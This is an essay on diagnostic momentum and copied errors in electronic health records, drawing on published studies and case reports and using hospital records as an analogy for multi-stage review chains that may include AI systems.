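# Copied Errors and Diagnostic Momentum in Medical Records as a Model of Oversight Chains

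## How a diagnosis passes from one clinician to the next

Diagnostic momentum is the growing acceptance of a diagnosis as it passes between clinicians, without new evidence for it. Hospital patients usually see several clinicians, such as nurses, emergency physicians, ward teams and family doctors, and each one writes down what they think is wrong for the next to read. This usually saves work and does no harm. But when the first diagnosis is wrong, later clinicians may treat it as settled because so many colleagues have written it down, and the mistake can persist even after evidence against it appears.

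Other kinds of work also use oversight chains, in which several reviewers look at the same matter in sequence and each judges partly from what earlier reviewers wrote. Some organisations now include AI systems in these chains, with one model summarising a case and another model, or a person, approving it from the summary. Hospitals have used oversight chains for much longer and have kept the notes, so researchers can count the errors and trace what happened to them.

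### The "PE" case

*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012), published on PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with new chest pain. The physician saw "PE" in his electronic record under past medical history, where it means pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. One clot makes another more likely, so once tests had ruled out a heart problem, the physician ordered a CT scan of the chest. When the physician went to explain why, the patient said he had never had an embolism or taken blood thinners.

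The physician traced the entry in the computer. It was several years old and was also on the problem list, the stored list of diagnoses and health issues that every later clinician sees. The letters "PE" first appeared nearly a decade earlier, in a place where they clearly meant "physical examination". Hirschtick thinks a physician probably copied and pasted them under the wrong heading, after which others repeatedly carried the embolism forward. The man was not harmed, and his record now states that he never had an embolism.

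Hirschtick was not sure that the correction would last. Entries listing the embolism far outnumbered the one correcting it, and the next doctor might well copy from an old admission note. He suggested that nobody had checked because doctors who signed a handwritten note felt they were vouching for its contents, whereas doctors who click a mouse seem to vouch only for the accuracy of the copying. He offered this as an impression, without data.

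The case involved little bad reasoning. A physician who believes that a man with chest pain once had an embolism should consider another. That inference was sound, but it rested on a false premise that only the patient could have corrected.

### The stages of a hospital stay

The man with "PE" went home from the emergency department, but an admission leaves a longer record. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) mentions a patient who is admitted to the ward with "gastritis", an inflamed stomach lining, and later proves to have had a heart attack. Suppose the patient is a 60-year-old man whose wife thinks he ate something bad.

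The triage nurse, who sorts arrivals by urgency, writes the first note. It records the patient's upper abdominal pain since last night, his pulse and blood pressure, and perhaps his wife's theory of the cause. When the emergency physician reads the note, all the source evidence is still available. Source evidence is what a claim rests on, as opposed to a summary of it. Here it consists of the patient, whom the physician can question and examine, and a heart tracing, which takes minutes.

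The emergency physician then has to name the problem, often while results are pending, and writes "gastritis" in the note. The admitting team reads it next. In the United States that is often a hospitalist, a doctor who works mainly with inpatients. In Britain it is commonly an acute medicine team, and in many large Indian hospitals a named consultant or specialty unit. The transfer of a patient, with information and responsibility, from one clinician or team to another is called a handoff. Kshatri proposes that the patient, the information, the working diagnosis and the responsibility for reassessing it must all move together. Kshatri synthesised this scheme from earlier work, and nobody has validated it.

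The ward team can still examine the man, but treatment may already have changed the evidence. Kshatri describes a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, who arrives with low blood pressure, receives fluids and reaches the ward with a normal reading. The ward team can then learn how ill the patient was only from what the emergency staff wrote or said. Pending tests are another weak point because it may be unclear which team should check the results.

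On the ward, doctors write a progress note every day. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,938 of these notes from two University of Washington hospitals. Residents, who are doctors in training, and hospitalists wrote most of them. A sample of 250 notes averaged about 16 views each, from nurses, physicians, administrators and others. Colleagues read a note less often if it was signed late in the day, and 29 per cent of notes were signed after 4 p.m.

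Clinicians commonly copied the previous day's assessment and added to it, so the note grew into a running summary of the hospital stay. Copy-forward starts a new note from the text of an earlier one, and copy-paste transfers selected passages. The record system also automatically inserts templated text, such as laboratory results and standard phrases.

A ward holds more source evidence than any other stage, but doctors leave much of it unread. Nurses watch the patient around the clock and write down what they see. PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* cites an audit by Hripcsak and colleagues in which senior and junior physicians opened fewer than 20 per cent of nurses' notes. About 16 per cent of the nurses' notes were never read by anyone but their author.

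When the man leaves the hospital, a ward doctor condenses his stay into a discharge summary for his family doctor and any later hospital team. If "gastritis" is still in the daily notes, it will probably appear at the top of the summary. These readers don't have the patient in front of them or a colleague nearby who examined him. The heart tracing is still in the hospital's files, but a reader needs a reason to open it.

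The problem list keeps even less of the reasoning. In Britain, the Professional Record Standards Body's *Guidance for recording problems and diagnoses in electronic health records* places unconfirmed diagnoses on the list along with confirmed ones. It provides separate terms for different degrees of certainty, but they help only if someone enters them and keeps them up to date. Miller, Biro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Documenting Diagnosis* that no diagnostic code exists for "I don't know", so coding may push an unsure doctor to choose a code more definite than the evidence supports.

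Months later, a clinician who has never met the man opens his record. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) used the audit logs of 9,775 follow-up visits to an academic eye clinic to measure how much of the record doctors read. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6 per cent of the notes available. Eye clinics may be unusual in this, but a clinician who opens one note sees the latest version of the history and gets little idea of where it began. By then the patient is back in the room, which is how the error in the "PE" entry was finally caught.

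### Working diagnoses, errors and momentum

A working diagnosis is a provisional explanation on which treatment starts before the evidence is complete. Emergency medicine could not function without it, but a later reader can mistake the writer's hypothesis for a finding. This is an easy mistake because the word "diagnosis" is ambiguous. AHRQ notes in a brief on terminology that some people use it for a working hypothesis open to revision, while it can also mean the label itself. PRSB uses "confirmed" to mean that clinicians are confident enough in a diagnosis to have no current plan for further investigation, so a reader who takes the word as proof may be relying on someone's decision to stop looking.

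The usual definition of diagnostic error, from the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), is a failure to explain a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to tell the patient the explanation. AHRQ reports critics' objection that no one has settled what "accurate" and "timely" require. It adds that people usually detect such errors after the fact, when knowing the outcome influences their judgement. Under the National Academies' definition, the "PE" entry was arguably not a diagnostic error, because the physician did not settle on a wrong explanation of the chest pain. The entry was a false statement in the record that might have led to a diagnostic error.

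Two further terms describe errors by a single clinician. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information received and adjusting too little to what follows, a bias that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Premature closure is adopting a diagnosis without adequate verification. Diagnostic momentum, by contrast, usually takes several people. The term goes back to Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada, whose *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002) listed "diagnosis momentum", also called "diagnostic creep", among thirty biases and failed mental shortcuts. In his account somebody, not necessarily a clinician, forms an opinion about the cause of the symptoms. A relative passes it to the patient, the patient to a paramedic, and the paramedic to a nurse, and by the time a physician hears it the opinion may seem almost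 certain. Croskerry granted that a label is convenient shorthand, but whoever accepts it also accepts someone else's reasoning. He advised physicians who receive a patient with a diagnosis attached to review the evidence themselves, especially at a change of shift.

Diagnostic momentum entered medicine as Croskerry's description, as an experienced doctor, of something he taught others to watch for, without the psychological research that anchoring had behind it. He wrote that no such catalogue had existed before his, and for the entry on momentum he cited only his own conference talks, which began in 1994. Kshatri, who applies the idea to hospital admissions 24 years later, still illustrates it with invented examples. The pattern is plausible, and the "PE" case shows that something like it happens, but neither paper establishes how often.

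Correct diagnoses gain momentum in the same way as wrong ones, so momentum does not prove that a diagnosis is wrong. If every doctor on a ward started from scratch each morning, care would be slow and probably dangerous.

### Errors created and errors passed on

Somebody put "PE" under the wrong heading once, and the error then propagated, meaning that it survived from one stage of a chain into the next. PSNet has a second case of this kind. A 56-year-old man asked for his records before moving to another state, and a physician new to the clinic noticed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy on his problem list. Somebody had pasted in the history of his wife, who often came to his appointments, and it had stayed in his record for several years despite many opportunities to notice the mistake.

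Creating errors and passing them on require different remedies. Suppose a wrong entry has the same chance *s* of getting past each later reader, whatever happened before. Its chance of getting past *n* readers is then *sⁿ*. If nine in ten errors get past each reader, 59 per cent remain after five readers, but if eight in ten do, only 33 per cent remain. This modest improvement at each stage removes almost half of the errors that would have reached the end, about as much as halving the number of errors made in the first place. The figures are invented, and real readers are less independent than the calculation assumes, since one reader may trust an entry because the previous one did.

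A copied sentence can also become false when the patient's condition changes. In another case on PSNet, a 38-year-old man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. The surgical team's notes for days 5 to 10 contained identical examinations, including the phrase "moves all extremities". A nurse wrote on day 7 that he pulled his legs away from a stimulus, on day 8 that he did not, and on day 9 that he could not move them. On day 13 a repeat MRI scan showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord in his neck. Surgeons operated at once, but six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below that level.

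The copied phrase may have been accurate when a doctor first typed it, but the text stayed the same after the patient's condition changed. The progress notes also never mentioned that a scan on day 6 had shown a small amount of blood or fluid near the cord. PSNet's commentary leaves open whether the doctors ignored the nurses' notes, failed to examine the patient or never received the warning.

### The hospital record as an oversight chain

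Upstream stages come earlier in a chain, and downstream stages come later. The parts of a hospital record correspond fairly well to the parts of an oversight chain.

| Feature of the chain | Counterpart in a hospital | In the "PE" case |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | The patient, test results, original documents | The man's own memory; the note from nearly a decade before |
| Upstream summary | Earlier notes, discharge summary, problem list | "PE" under past medical history |
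| Downstream reviewer | The clinician who reads the record and then acts | The emergency physician |
| Propagation | Copy-forward, copy-paste, an entry left on a list | Years of repeated entries |
| Boundary check, a comparison with source evidence before the next stage uses the output | Asking or examining the patient again, opening the original result | The conversation about the CT scan, which happened by luck |
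| Correction | An edit to the record | One line denying the embolism |

The table has no row for independent review, where the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the earlier conclusion, because nothing in an ordinary hospital stay guarantees it. The emergency physician, for example, read "PE" before speaking to the patient about it.

Medical records are an imperfect model of other oversight chains. Clinicians read notes mainly to treat patients, and check a colleague's work only incidentally. Patients also change from day to day, so a note that was correct when written can become outdated, which can't happen to a statement about a fixed document. Finally, patients can point out unprompted that a summary is wrong. Reviewers of contracts or code have no equivalent source of correction, which suggests that some non-medical chains have one fewer safeguard than hospitals.

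### Three grades of outcome

People who try to stop errors from spreading measure success in different ways. Less copying is the easiest result to measure, because software can count the words two notes share without anyone knowing whether those words are true. It is harder to show that fewer wrong statements appear in later notes, because someone has to compare the notes with source evidence. Patients care about fewer missed diagnoses or harms, but these are difficult to study because serious cases are uncommon and investigators often have to judge them in hindsight.

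Reducing copying, removing false entries and reducing harm are separate outcomes, and achieving one does not guarantee the next. If the hospital had disabled its paste function, doctors would have copied less, but one could still have retyped "PE" from the old note. If one doctor had asked the patient about his history years earlier, the false entry could have been removed while copying continued at the same rate. Removing it would probably not have changed any count of harm, since the patient suffered none. AHRQ calls an error without harm a near miss.

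The paralysed man's case does count as a harm. But even in his case, deleting "moves all extremities" from six days of notes might not have saved the use of his legs, though it would have made the record more truthful. A doctor also needed to examine his legs or read the nurse's notes, and order the scan sooner.

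## How errors spread when notes are copied

Most of the text in a doctor's daily progress note is usually copied from the previous day's note, pasted from elsewhere in the record or inserted by a template. The doctor may type or dictate only a few lines.

Imported, template and copied text go wrong in different ways. Laboratory values are usually current because the system fetches them afresh, but the doctor may not have looked at them. A stock phrase for a normal lung examination is true only if somebody listened to the lungs. A copied sentence can be out of date by the next morning, and it stays that way until somebody notices that it needs changing.

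Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, spent about 100 hours observing surgical teams at a US teaching hospital. One resident was sure they had recorded that a patient's feeding tube was removed, then scrolled down and realised that yesterday's text, which said the tube was still in, had probably been copied over with the rest. The resident said that checking for this every time was tedious. An error can also get through after a reader notices it. A senior surgeon described reading that staples had closed a patient's wound. The surgeon never uses staples on skin and knew that the words came from an older note, but had no time to correct them and did not tell the writer.

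### Why clinicians copy

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, regard copying as a rational response to the design of the record. Each clinician writes a separate note for every visit and every day on a ward, so a fact that stays true for years gets buried under newer notes unless someone copies it into the latest one.

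To estimate what readers would face without copying, the researchers also calculated how many notes a reader must open to collect 500 words of new text. Telephone notes contain little copied text, but they average only 42 new words each, so the reader needs about a dozen. An admission note averages 798 new words, so one is enough. Two of the three researchers list affiliations with health software companies, and they propose redesigned software as the remedy, but their point about scattered information still holds.

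Clinicians say they copy notes because of their workload. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at an academic health centre in Oregon. One senior doctor admitted to copying more on busy days, and another thought trainees could not possibly manage without it. Most interviewees had learned to use the copy tools from colleagues, without formal teaching. Some residents urged medical students to start copying early, while senior doctors wanted them to practise writing and thinking for themselves.

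Payment rules have also encouraged long notes. Under rules from 1995 and 1997, the US agency that runs Medicare set payment partly by how many body systems a doctor had asked about and examined. *Following the money*, a study of copied counselling notes, reports that a doctor could also justify a higher charge by documenting that counselling took up more than half of the visit. A doctor can paste a full examination or a paragraph about counselling into a note in seconds.

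The agency stopped requiring a count of body systems in changes that took effect in 2021 and 2023, and now asks only for what is relevant. According to the commentary on PSNet, doctors using one of the leading record systems then spent somewhat less time on their notes, but the notes kept getting longer. In late 2024 and early 2025, surgeons still told Lee and colleagues that a good note was one that met billing requirements. One surgeon had built the department's templates to include a set number of body systems, so notes made from them would keep following the old rule. The skin had a separate entry because otherwise it would not count.

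### How much of a note is copied

Early estimates of how often notes contained copied text varied widely, partly because researchers defined copying differently. Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 publications on the subject in *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*. In one sample of 239 outpatient notes, about 11 per cent contained copied material. In a study of intensive care notes, 82 per cent of residents' assessments and plans had at least a fifth of their text copied.

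Measurement improved once record systems began to log the origin of every character. For *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, used such a log to study 23,630 hospital notes by 460 clinicians. According to Miller's *Copy, paste, repeat* for the American Medical Association, clinicians had typed 18 per cent of the text in a typical note and pasted 46 per cent, and the other 36 per cent came from sources such as laboratory results.

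Steinkamp and colleagues studied a much larger collection of 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. Their software marked any run of ten words that had appeared earlier in the same patient's record. Half of all text was duplicate. The proportion rose from 33.0 per cent in notes from 2015 to 54.2 per cent in notes from 2020, though a change in the hospitals' inpatient record system during that period may explain part of the rise. Slightly less than half of the duplicated text matched a note by a different author, though some of that may reflect shared templates. Neither the San Francisco nor the Pennsylvania researchers checked whether the copied words were true.

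### Errors in copied intensive care notes

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied a medical intensive care unit at an academic hospital in Oregon, where residents write most of the documentation. They first measured 60,127 notes written between 2017 and 2022. The median note by a resident had 10,690 characters, or about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. The median note by an attending, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, had 1,922 characters.

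Over those six years, residents' notes grew by 21 per cent. Copied text rose from 42 to 56 per cent of the total, while text that residents typed or dictated fell from 18 to 9 per cent. The copied share of attendings' notes did not change.

Workload affected copying less than the Oregon interviews suggest. Grattan and colleagues scored each day by how many notes a resident wrote, relative to that resident's usual range. They compared these scores with features of the notes using rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Workload correlated strongly with note length (0.86), weakly with templated text (0.23), and hardly at all with the share of text that was copied (0.07). Residents may copy so much on ordinary days that busy days add little.

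To check accuracy, the researchers randomly picked 15 notes by residents from each month of 2022, 180 in all, and dropped seven because the patient had left the unit that day. In the remaining 173 notes, the software highlighted copied text and masked everything else. One reviewer then compared the highlighted text with medication records, laboratory values, radiology reports, signed orders and specialists' recommendations from the 24 hours before the resident finished the note.

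Every note contained copied text, and 79 contained text by another author. In 18 notes, another author had written the entire physical examination. The reviewer found 521 errors, an average of about three per note reviewed. The errors were in 149 notes, or 86 per cent of the total.

| Type of error | Meaning | Example from the review | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out something that happened | The patient had an order for ampicillin, an antibiotic, every four hours, but the plan did not mention it | 320 |
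| Commission | The note contradicts the evidence | The note said "holding quetiapine", but the patient was still receiving the drug | 143 |
| Temporal | The statement no longer matches the patient's condition | The note said that an oxygen reading had improved and the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug; the reading had since fallen and the team had restarted it | 58 |

Of the 521 errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan, where the doctor tells colleagues what they think is wrong and what they intend to do. The other 71 were in the review of imaging. A daily safety checklist, meant to prompt residents to look, accounted for 86 of the errors in the plan.

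These numbers do not show that copying caused the errors, because the reviewer did not check any typed text. A resident who writes a plan from scratch can also forget the ampicillin. Omissions, which made up 61 per cent of the total, are particularly hard to attribute to copying. If the typed text stayed masked throughout, an antibiotic that the resident had typed in that morning would have counted as missing.

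If copying caused these errors, notes with more copied text should also have more of them. Only temporal errors followed that pattern, and the correlation was weak (0.22). Temporal errors also became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital (a correlation of 0.15). Errors of omission and commission were unrelated to the share of copied text. This is evidence against copying having a strong effect on them, but it isn't decisive, because most of the notes were heavily copied and there were few lightly copied ones to compare them with.

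The boundary between the types is also uncertain. A resident copied the words "no new imaging" from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had since undergone two scans or X-rays. The reviewer classed this as an error of commission, but the statement may well have been true when first written, which would make the error temporal. Only one reviewer classed the errors, so nobody can tell how often a second would have disagreed.

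Grattan and colleagues found that reused text in this unit often disagreed with the rest of the record. Although their title refers to propagation, they reviewed a random sample of separate notes and did not follow any error from one day's note to the next. They also did not assess whether any error affected a patient's care. They acknowledge that they may have missed some errors, such as a wrong account of the patient's complaints, because no other document could confirm them. They may also have counted correct text as an error when a doctor placed an order just after the text was complete.

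Tsou and colleagues cite a survey of 143 dermatology residents in which 83 per cent said they had copied an earlier author's account of a patient's medical, social or family history without confirming it. "PE" could have survived for years this way. Tsou and colleagues also cite a review of 60 hospital charts in which nearly 90 per cent of copied notes had substantial changes and only 6 of 372 were unchanged. Even with such edits, a doctor can rewrite the day's plan and leave the old history as it was.

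### From a wrong note to a missed diagnosis

Tsou and colleagues found only two studies that linked copying to clinical outcomes. In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) searched 212,165 primary care visits at two US health systems in 2006 and 2007. They used software to find visits followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or another visit for care. Physicians read all of those records and a random sample of visits that met neither condition, and identified 190 diagnostic errors. They counted an error only if information available at the first visit should have led to the right diagnosis or to further tests.

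In 7.4 per cent of the 190 cases, the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for that visit. In 35.7 per cent of those, copying mistakes had contributed to the error. The arithmetic is short:

- 7.4 per cent of 190 is about 14 cases with copied notes.
- 35.7 per cent of 14 is 5 cases in which copying contributed.
- 5 out of 190 is 2.6 per cent.

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Singh and colleagues also do not report how often clinicians had copied notes at visits without a diagnostic error, so the 7.4 per cent does not show that copying raises the risk of error. The visits took place about a decade before the San Francisco researchers found that nearly half of a typical hospital note was pasted, and the share may well be different now. Other failures were far more common in these records. Problems with taking the patient's history were involved in 56.3 per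 cent of the breakdowns between patient and clinician, and the first note listed no alternative diagnoses in 81.1 per cent of all cases.

The second study, by Turchin and colleagues, examined advice on diet and exercise for people with diabetes. Patients reached their blood sugar target about four times as fast with each additional episode per month of counselling recorded in freshly written text. Patients whose counselling appeared only as copied text reached it no faster than those who had none. One likely explanation is that some of the copied paragraphs recorded conversations that never took place, but the comparison cannot confirm this because doctors who write fresh notes may also differ in other ways.

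### A percentage that lost its denominator

The figure from Singh and colleagues was itself misreported. In the PSNet article *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, Dean (2018) wrote that expert review attributed more than 35 per cent of the 190 errors to copying and pasting mistakes. That would be about 68 errors, not 5. Dean also changed "contribute" to "attributed". The percentage is easy to misread because the words "of these cases" stand well before the 35.7 per cent in the original sentence, and a hurried reader could take it as a share of all 190 errors.

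Dean cites the review by Tsou and colleagues in the same paragraph, and that review gives the correct figure, 2.6 per cent, in both its summary and its main text. A year before Dean, Miller's article for the American Medical Association had kept the qualification that the 35.7 per cent applied only to patients whose charts contained copied notes. I.M. Matters (2013), a newsletter of the American College of Physicians, had reported only the 7.4 per cent.

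Dean's article shows an error entering the literature when one writer condensed another's sentence. A smaller inaccuracy then spread by something close to copy-paste. Tsou and colleagues' summary says that copying "led to" 2.6 per cent of errors in which a missed diagnosis required patients to seek unplanned care. But 13 of the 190 errors came from control visits, which were not followed by such care, and Singh and colleagues had claimed only that copying contributed. The Joint Commission's safety bulletin, *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs*, repeats the summary's sentence almost word for word. Readers have reason to trust the bulletin's wording because the Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and few will compare it with a table from 2013.

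All these writers specialized in the hazards of copying and had access to the source. The next reader cannot tell from a published percentage alone that a condition attached to it has been left out.

### Individual cases and malpractice claims

Case reports show how a copied statement can lead to harm, but not how often this happens. Tsou and colleagues describe a chemotherapy patient with a previous lung clot whose admission note included a plan to give heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to another service, doctors copied the sentence for five days, presumably thinking it meant that the patient was already receiving the drug. Shortly after leaving hospital, the patient had another lung clot.

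In another case, a family doctor copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years. The patient was supposed to have a stress test for possible heart disease, and died of a heart attack. In a third case, an infant with fever had recently travelled to a country where tuberculosis is common, but the first note recorded no exposure to the disease. Notes from later visits repeated this error for two weeks, until emergency doctors diagnosed tuberculous meningitis. The child survived with lasting damage.

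The record of the man paralysed after his motorcycle crash contained two of the types of error that Grattan and colleagues count. "Moves all extremities" was, at least by day 9, a temporal error, and the missing scan result was an omission. The scan had shown no pressure on the spinal cord on day 6, so the loss of movement that the nurse recorded on day 9 was new and called for another scan.

The nurse also wrote "team aware" in the day 9 entry. If that was right, the surgeons knew about the paralysis and kept signing notes that contradicted it. PSNet's commentary suggests that the nurse may instead have told a team that was not responsible for the patient. The copied examinations make it harder to find out which happened, because they cannot show whether anyone examined his legs on a given day. Copying therefore hid a change from colleagues and also spoiled the evidence that investigators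 would need to prevent another case.

Malpractice claims give another rough idea of scale. CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, reports that about 1 per cent of the claims closed between 2017 and 2021 in its national database involved problems with electronic records. About a third of those, or roughly three in every thousand claims overall, involved copied or pre-filled text. These claims were more likely than others to end in a payment, but the average payment was not significantly different. Claims undercount harm because most injured patients never sue, and the database records copying only if somebody notices it.

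Studies have attributed little serious harm to copying, but their measurements are weak. Investigators can attribute an error to copying only when they recognise the copied text and can see what it replaced. If a physician fails to reconsider a diagnosis because six earlier notes repeat it, the record may not show that copying contributed to the error.

### Limits on copying

The bluntest remedy is to stop clinicians from copying. In *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (2022), Cheng, Wu and colleagues in Taiwan used inpatient records to examine whether restricting doctors' use of copy-paste improved care, and concluded that it "potentially" did. Grattan and colleagues cite this work when they say that banning copy-paste reduced hospital readmissions, but they add that bans have not proved a lasting way to curb its use.

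Fewer readmissions would benefit patients, and no other remedy for copying has evidence of such a benefit. But readmissions depend on many things besides notes, including how early a hospital sends people home, so a lower rate does not show whether the notes became more accurate. To draw a lesson for oversight chains, researchers would need to count false statements in the notes before and after the restriction. Without that count, they cannot tell whether the restriction stopped errors from spreading or care improved for some other reason.

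Corby and colleagues consider a ban on copying and pasting unworkable, partly because the paste function belongs to the computer's operating system and a hospital cannot easily remove it. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a ban alone would scatter information across more notes. A doctor who is not allowed to copy an old but important fact must retype it or trust the next reader to find it. Tsou and colleagues cite a concern that retyping introduces more errors.

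Clinicians also want to keep copying notes, even though some see risks in it. In a large survey of physicians cited by Tsou and colleagues, 82 per cent wanted the practice to continue, although 25 per cent agreed that it made a progress note more likely to lead to a mistake in care. Nearly 80 per cent said it had improved the documentation of the whole hospital stay. People in the Oregon interviews valued copying for keeping colleagues informed and for reproducing a radiologist's report exactly. They called it "a survival mechanism" and a "necessary evil", and some felt guilty about signing text they had not had time to check.

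The interviewees had volunteered after an earlier survey, and only two were residents or fellows, the group that reportedly relies on copying most. Their hospital had also been discussing a ban, which may have made them defensive. Still, their reasoning explains why a ban would lose its effect over time. The writer saves time immediately, while any harm from an outdated sentence falls on a later reader or the patient. Grattan and colleagues cite some studies of outpatient clinics suggesting that copying does not help doctors finish their notes sooner, but a doctor with many notes to write is unlikely to test that.

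### Redesigned templates and training

A template that imports results automatically can fill a note with results the writer hasn't read. In *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tested a template that imported little automatically, at four US teaching hospitals. The old notes had pulled in every laboratory value, whereas writers using the new template were meant to state which of the day's results mattered. First-year residents attended a lecture on documentation and could then choose whether to use the template.

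Faculty members graded 200 notes from before the change and 199 from after it, with three graders for each note. Average length fell from 361 lines to 265, and residents signed their notes about 75 minutes earlier in the day. The share of notes that included only relevant results rose from 29 to 63 per cent. Graders also rated the new notes more accurate, at 4.1 on a five-point scale, up from 3.8.

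That rating is the strongest evidence from any of these projects that false statements decreased, but it is weak. The graders belonged to the study team, knew which notes came from which period and often disagreed with one another. They gave an overall impression of accuracy rather than counting errors. The residents had also gained several months' experience between the autumn and spring samples. The share of notes copied from another physician fell from 14 to 5 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant.

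Results also differed between hospitals. At the two Californian hospitals that had designed the template, at least 90 per cent of the later notes used it and all quality scores improved. At a third hospital, in San Diego, only 21 per cent of the later notes used it, partly because residents were used to importing results for their ward rounds. Iowa's residents used it in 79 per cent of notes, but quality scores there did not improve. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the template suited its designers' hospitals better, or that some lectures were more persuasive. They collected the later notes within one spring, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

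A later project, *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*, introduced new templates on three hospital campuses. Clinicians adopted them quickly, and notes on the general medicine wards became 40 per cent shorter on average. The project team measured length and use, which do not show whether the remaining text was true. Shorter notes are easier to check, but they can still contain a one-line error such as a false "history of pulmonary embolism".

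### Marking copied text

A hospital can also allow copying but make it visible. Tsou and colleagues' review was part of a project by a partnership of clinicians, software companies and safety organisations. The partnership's first two recommendations were that record systems should make copied material easy to identify and show where it came from. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology strongly supported both. The partnership also asked hospitals to train staff and monitor how they copy. Several of the Oregon interviewees also wanted copied text to be identifiable, and suggested distinct typefaces, quotation marks or an alert when somebody opens it. Others hoped that AI scribes would remove the need to copy.

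Software that marks copied text has existed for years. The system that Wang and colleagues used for their character count can show any clinician which words were typed, imported or pasted, but it hides this information by default, as Healthcare IT News reported in *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records*. In 2018 Dean knew of very few organisations that used such tools systematically to teach or correct their staff. None of these sources describes a hospital that turned on the marking for everyone and then counted copying, false statements or harm. The case for marking therefore rests on expert agreement and users' wishes, without evidence that it reduces errors or that any reduction would last.

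Marking copied text would probably help, but only to a limited extent. Tsou and colleagues mention a comatose patient whose notes said "postoperative day 2" for five and a half weeks, until a physician wrongly told the family that the patient had just had surgery. A visible date of origin beside that phrase would probably have prevented the physician's mistake. Highlighting alone might not have, because when 56 per cent of a note is copied, more than half of the page is highlighted, and readers may soon stop noticing. CRICO recommends showing the date as well as marking the text as copied, which at least lets readers distinguish yesterday's text from last month's.

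Grattan and colleagues also caution that the software can credit whoever last passed the text on, rather than the original author. A reader would then see an entry like "PE" attributed to a colleague's recent admission note, and might find that reassuring. Their own review demonstrates a better use of the marking. One reviewer used the highlights to decide where to look, then opened the medication record and the radiology reports. The reviewer had time to do this only because it was a research project, and even then could manage no more than 180 notes.

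## How wrong entries persist on problem lists and allergy lists

The false embolism in the "PE" case was on the man's problem list as well as in his notes. An entry on a problem list or allergy list stays visible until someone removes it, unlike a sentence in a note, which someone has to copy into the next one.

Software also responds to stored entries, showing a warning whenever a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose allergy list includes it. Olans, Witt and colleagues (2025), in *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history*, object that any listing of the allergy triggers the warning, even if nobody has described the reaction or tested for it. The warning also appears for related antibiotics, and it keeps appearing after the patient has taken penicillin safely, although the same record documents this.

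Stored entries usually come with little explanation. Most systems make the details of an allergic reaction optional, and *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (Molloy, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which 30 to 50 per cent of allergy entries lacked the information a clinician needs to judge the risk. Few entries have a review date either. For example, *Digital Tattoos in Infectious Diseases Management* (Hagiya, 2026) reports that hospitals have few criteria for removing labels that mark a patient as a carrier of drug-resistant bacteria, so a label can stay for years after the patient has cleared the bacteria.

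Problem lists also lack an owner. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* (Senior, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient at Duke University's hospitals whose list had active entries for a lung nodule, lung cancer, and lung cancer that had spread to the brain. Clinicians had added each entry as they learned more, and nobody had removed the earlier ones. In a sample of 50 patients there, the median list had 12 entries and the longest had 59.

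In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (2023), Wright, Schreiber and colleagues describe their earlier interviews with and observation of 63 clinicians. Some had stopped updating problem lists because they found them so incomplete. The lists then got worse, and other clinicians stopped updating them too.

### How accurate problem lists are

*Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* (King, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) checked the problem lists of 200 patients with heart failure, aged 65 or over, who came to a North Carolina emergency department in 2019. A trained reviewer read each patient's emergency notes, hospital summaries, clinic notes and records from other health systems. The researchers sorted the conditions into 37 groups and compared them with the problem list.

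The study reports each condition's positive predictive value (the share of listed cases that the chart confirmed) and sensitivity (the share of cases in the chart that were also on the list). Among the ten most common conditions, positive predictive value ranged from 88 to 100 per cent, while sensitivity ranged from 29 to 85 per cent.

| Condition | Listed cases that the chart confirmed | Cases in the chart that were on the list |
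|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure without complications | 100% | 78% |
| Chronic lung disease | 98% | 76% |
| Stroke and related disease | 97% | 57% |
| Depression | 93% | 52% |
| Obesity | 89% | 29% |

The average patient had 5.4 of these conditions besides heart failure. The list included 3.7 of them, omitted 1.7 and added about 0.3 that the chart did not support. Missing conditions outnumbered false ones by more than five to one, and only 35 of the 200 lists matched the chart exactly.

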